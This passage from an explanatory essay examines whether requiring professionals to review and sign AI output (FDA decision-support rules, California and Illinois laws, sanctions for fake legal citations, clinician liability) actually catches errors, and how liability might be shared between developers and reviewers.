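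Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for a tool that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from data such as blood pressure and smoking history, but it would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the urgency test used to belong to the third criterion, and that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

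The FDA's reason is that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. The experiments on time pressure only partly support this, but the exclusion still makes sense because a doctor with no time to check the output can't review it independently.

The fourth criterion concerns whether the software is meant to let clinicians check its recommendations. Developers may sometimes need to run usability tests, but the guidance doesn't require proof that clinicians catch errors. Software that meets all four criteria isn't subject to FDA scrutiny as a device, so the clinician's opportunity to check it partly replaces the regulator's check, even if clinicians rarely check.

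### What California and Illinois reward

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) covers clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must begin with a disclaimer that AI generated it, and must explain how to reach a person. In a live chat, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout. These requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

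The law doesn't define those words, so a doctor who skims a draft for five seconds might qualify as easily as one who opens the patient's notes, unless a court or medical board interprets the phrase more strictly.

The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read AI-written messages, but it also removes a warning that could help when the reviewer misses an error. The amlodipine patient knows her doctor stopped the tablet last week, so a disclaimer might lead her to suspect a mistake and call the clinic. Without one, she might reasonably assume the doctor had changed her mind.

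Illinois is stricter about therapy. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, a licensed therapist may let AI produce a treatment plan only if she reviews and approves it. She can't let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, even if she reviews what it says. The ban includes conversations meant to understand a client's thoughts or emotions, so a therapy service apparently couldn't copy g-AMIE's design, in which an AI takes the history and a professional gives the advice later.

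A California clinic that reviews AI output can therefore omit a disclaimer, while Illinois allows the use of AI in treatment plans only with review. Under the Illinois law, a therapist who uses AI also keeps "full responsibility" for its output. Penalties can reach $10,000 per violation, but the money goes to the state, and the Act doesn't settle whether an injured client could also sue the developer.

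### What a lawyer's signature means

In US federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes a lawyer responsible for what she files. By signing a filing, she certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who cites an invented case without looking it up has not made that inquiry, whether a person or an AI wrote the brief.

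The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' professional duties to generative AI. LawSites' *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) reports that the opinion advises lawyers never to rely on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. Joseph, Hollander & Craft's *Competence and the Lawyer's Use of GenAI* reports that, under the opinion, tools built for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has good reason from experience to rely on them.

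A lawyer's experience with a tool is a weak basis for trusting it if it only means that she hasn't noticed any errors. The lawyer in the opinion's example has a better basis, because she first compares the tool's summaries with the documents and finds them accurate. But even if she checked 50 summaries and found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 7%.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applies the same standard to every citation in a court filing. In his 2026 opinion in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.*, Judge John K. Bush wrote that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that a lawyer has not personally read and verified. The opinion concerns two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, whose briefs contained over two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations.

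For example, one brief cited "Jones v. Hamilton Cnty., 29 F.4th 647", but that citation leads to an unfair competition case from another court. The Sixth Circuit did decide a case called *Jones v. Hamilton County*. The brief cited it for the claim that people without lawyers are exempt from a certain kind of sanction, but the court had actually upheld that sanction. A lawyer who searched only for the case name might have been reassured and missed the problem that reading the opinion would have revealed.

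The judges asked Irion and Egli whether they had used generative AI and how they had checked the citations. The two lawyers refused to answer and accused the court of harassment. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court never expressly found that AI had produced the errors.

The court fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered them to pay, together, the other side's legal fees and double its costs for all three appeals. According to Mondaq, the other side reported $26,315.09 in fees and no costs, which brings the total to about $56,300. The court also referred both lawyers for possible discipline. It did not sanction their client, because it had no evidence that he took part.

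These penalties are a poor guide to what a lawyer would pay for missing one false citation. Rule 38, which covers frivolous appeals, lets the court award fees and costs even for an unintentional violation, but the court had to find bad faith to impose the fines. It also held both lawyers' earlier discipline and their defiance against them.

*Withers v. Aberdeen*, a June 2026 decision from Mississippi, is closer to a reviewer missing someone else's error. Two lawyers on opposing sides, one from Louisiana and one from Texas, had filed briefs citing invented cases. Each worked with a local lawyer who shared responsibility for the filings but didn't verify them. Mondaq reports that Judge Sharion Aycock found that the two out-of-state lawyers acted in bad faith and fined them $2,500 and $3,500. She considered the local lawyers merely negligent, but still fined them $1,000 each, removed them from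 the case and warned that local counsel can't rubber-stamp a colleague's filing.

### The case for making a professional sign

Supporters of sign-off argue that the professional has information that the AI lacks. The FDA expects clinicians to combine a recommendation with "other information and factors" they know about. The doctor in the amlodipine example is the right person to review the draft because she stopped the tablet and recorded why.

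They also argue that someone has to answer for the result. An AI can't lose a licence, pay a fine or explain itself to a patient. In *Whiting*, Bush writes that the main concern with ghostwriting, where one person writes a document and another takes credit for it, is that the true author would escape liability. When an AI writes the text, there may be no author to hold liable, so the person who signs has to accept liability.

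A signature also lets other people rely on the text without checking it again. After the Sixth Circuit found the fake citations, the court itself had to verify every citation in the briefs.

Sanctions give lawyers a reason to check by making them bear more of the loss from a missed error. Shaw and Nave's experiment with pay and feedback suggests this may work, although lawyers may not learn of a mistake for months.

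### The case against relying on the signature

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) argues that having clinicians review AI output shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who can't reliably catch the errors. AHRQ likewise warns that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers. The paper says that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, but the EU and FDA texts are narrower. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to override a system, and the FDA asks whether a clinician can review a recommendation, but neither requires approval of every output.

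Liability can distort a doctor's judgement. In one example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and considers it a harmless cyst, but an AI flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the AI's view, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she could be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

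Suppose an AI recommends biopsies for 20 patients whose doctor thinks they don't need one, and the AI is wrong about 19 of them. If the doctor overrides it every time, she spares 19 patients an unnecessary biopsy but delays one cancer diagnosis. Whether that is better than accepting its advice depends on how harmful the biopsies and the delay are. But if she expects to be held liable only for the delay, she has a reason to accept the AI's advice in all 20 cases, even though her review is meant to catch its errors.

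The argument that sanctions encourage good checking is stronger for legal citations than for diagnoses. A lawyer can usually find out for certain whether a case exists, and nobody will blame her for removing one that doesn't. A doctor may learn the right diagnosis only later, and both accepting and rejecting the AI's answer carry risks.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over what went wrong. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

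The description fits better the less control the reviewer had. It doesn't fit Steven Feldman in *Flycatcher*, who knew his tools didn't verify Westlaw citations and could have used a library. It fits a doctor much better if her hospital gives her 30 seconds to review each draft, withholds her visit notes from the model and then blames her alone for the amlodipine message.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them, so requiring it gives a false sense of security and makes flawed tools seem legitimate. He wrote about government decisions, not drafts by LLMs, but the FDA's fourth criterion and California's exemption carry the same risk. Both relax a safeguard when a professional can check the output or has checked it,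 without evidence that the check works.

### Have sanctions reduced false citations?

Bush set the fines in *Whiting* at $15,000 partly because smaller ones "have plainly been inadequate", citing the continuous stream of similar cases. Vaquill's rising count of US cases involving lawyers supports the claim that such cases keep coming.

But sanctions could be working even as the number of cases rises. If lawyers filed three times as many AI-assisted briefs and sanctions halved the share with false citations, the number of bad briefs would still rise by half. To measure the effect, researchers could run a citation checker on a random sample of briefs from each year, as Liu and colleagues did with older appeal briefs, and see whether the share with invented cases falls after courts impose larger fines.

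A rough calculation suggests why small fines might not be enough. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and checking a brief takes three hours, so the check costs her $900. Suppose also that her AI draft has a 74% chance of containing a false citation, as in the earlier 20-citation example, and that checking would remove it.

| Fine if the court notices | Average fine without a check, if the court always notices | Chance of being noticed that makes checking worthwhile |
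|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $740 | None |
| $3,500 | $2,590 | 35% |
| $15,000 | $11,100 | 8% |

The table leaves out discipline, lost clients and embarrassment, which may matter more to many lawyers than the fine. It also assumes that lawyers know the risk. The Louisiana lawyer in *Withers* said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases. Aycock found that she kept citing nonexistent cases after learning of the violations, and a bankruptcy court sanctioned her two months after the hearing. A judge's warning didn't stop her, though one case can't show how most lawyers respond.

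### Has anyone assigned liability in medicine?

No court or insurer seems to have published a decision assigning liability for an AI error that a clinician missed. Such errors could still harm patients and expose clinicians to lawsuits. The lack of decisions may reflect that most of these tools are new and that malpractice cases can take years and often settle privately. A patient may also never learn that an AI was involved, especially if a doctor's review removed the disclaimer.

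A court would probably ask whether the doctor was as careful as a reasonable doctor would have been in her position. Most physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues failed to flag the signs of ketoacidosis, so a doctor who missed them could argue that other doctors would have missed them too. The patient could reply that missing an emergency described in the message is careless however many doctors do it.

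### Sharing liability and testing the reviewers

One way to share liability is to let patients claim from the developer as well. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defect injures someone, another person's contributing mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so a developer couldn't reduce a patient's claim just by arguing that the doctor should have caught the error. The patient would still have to show that the software was defective, which could be difficult if it accurately repeated an outdated medication list.

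How responsibility is divided matters because developers can sometimes prevent an error more cheaply than reviewers can catch it. Suppose a hospital sends 100,000 AI-drafted replies a year, and 100 of them use an outdated medication list. If each of those causes $10,000 of harm, the total is $1 million a year.

| Remedy | Cost per year | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The developer gives the model the visit notes, which prevents 80% of these errors | $200,000 | $800,000 |
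| Doctors spend one more minute on every draft and catch a third of them | $250,000, at $150 an hour | About $333,000 |

If doctors bear all the liability, the developer has no direct reason to pay for the better remedy, although the hospital could demand it in the contract. If the developer bears all of it, doctors have less reason to read the drafts. Sharing the liability would give both a reason to act, but a court would still have to decide how much each should pay.

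Green proposes that institutions take on part of the burden of oversight. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a shift from human to institutional oversight. An institution that wants to use an AI system would have to justify and evaluate it, and the public would then have a democratic say in approving it.

A regulator could ask hospitals to show that their reviewers find errors, for example by catching at least half of the dangerous errors planted in a test. If reviewers caught 60 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 69%, so the hospital would barely pass. Reviewers who caught a third, as in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, would clearly fail.

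A minimum detection rate could also favor the arrangement that leaves more drafts wrong. If one tool is wrong in 10% of drafts and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 2% of all drafts remain wrong. If another is wrong in 2% and reviewers catch 40%, only 1.2% remain wrong, but the hospital using the second tool would fall below the minimum. A limit on errors left after review, weighted by severity, would avoid this problem, though the hospital would then have to audit its real drafts as well.

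Such tests would cost money, and small clinics might struggle to run them. The hospital would also have to repeat them after major software updates, since a new model may make different errors. But a doctor accused of missing an error could cite the results as evidence of how often competent reviewers catch that kind of error in the time her hospital allows.
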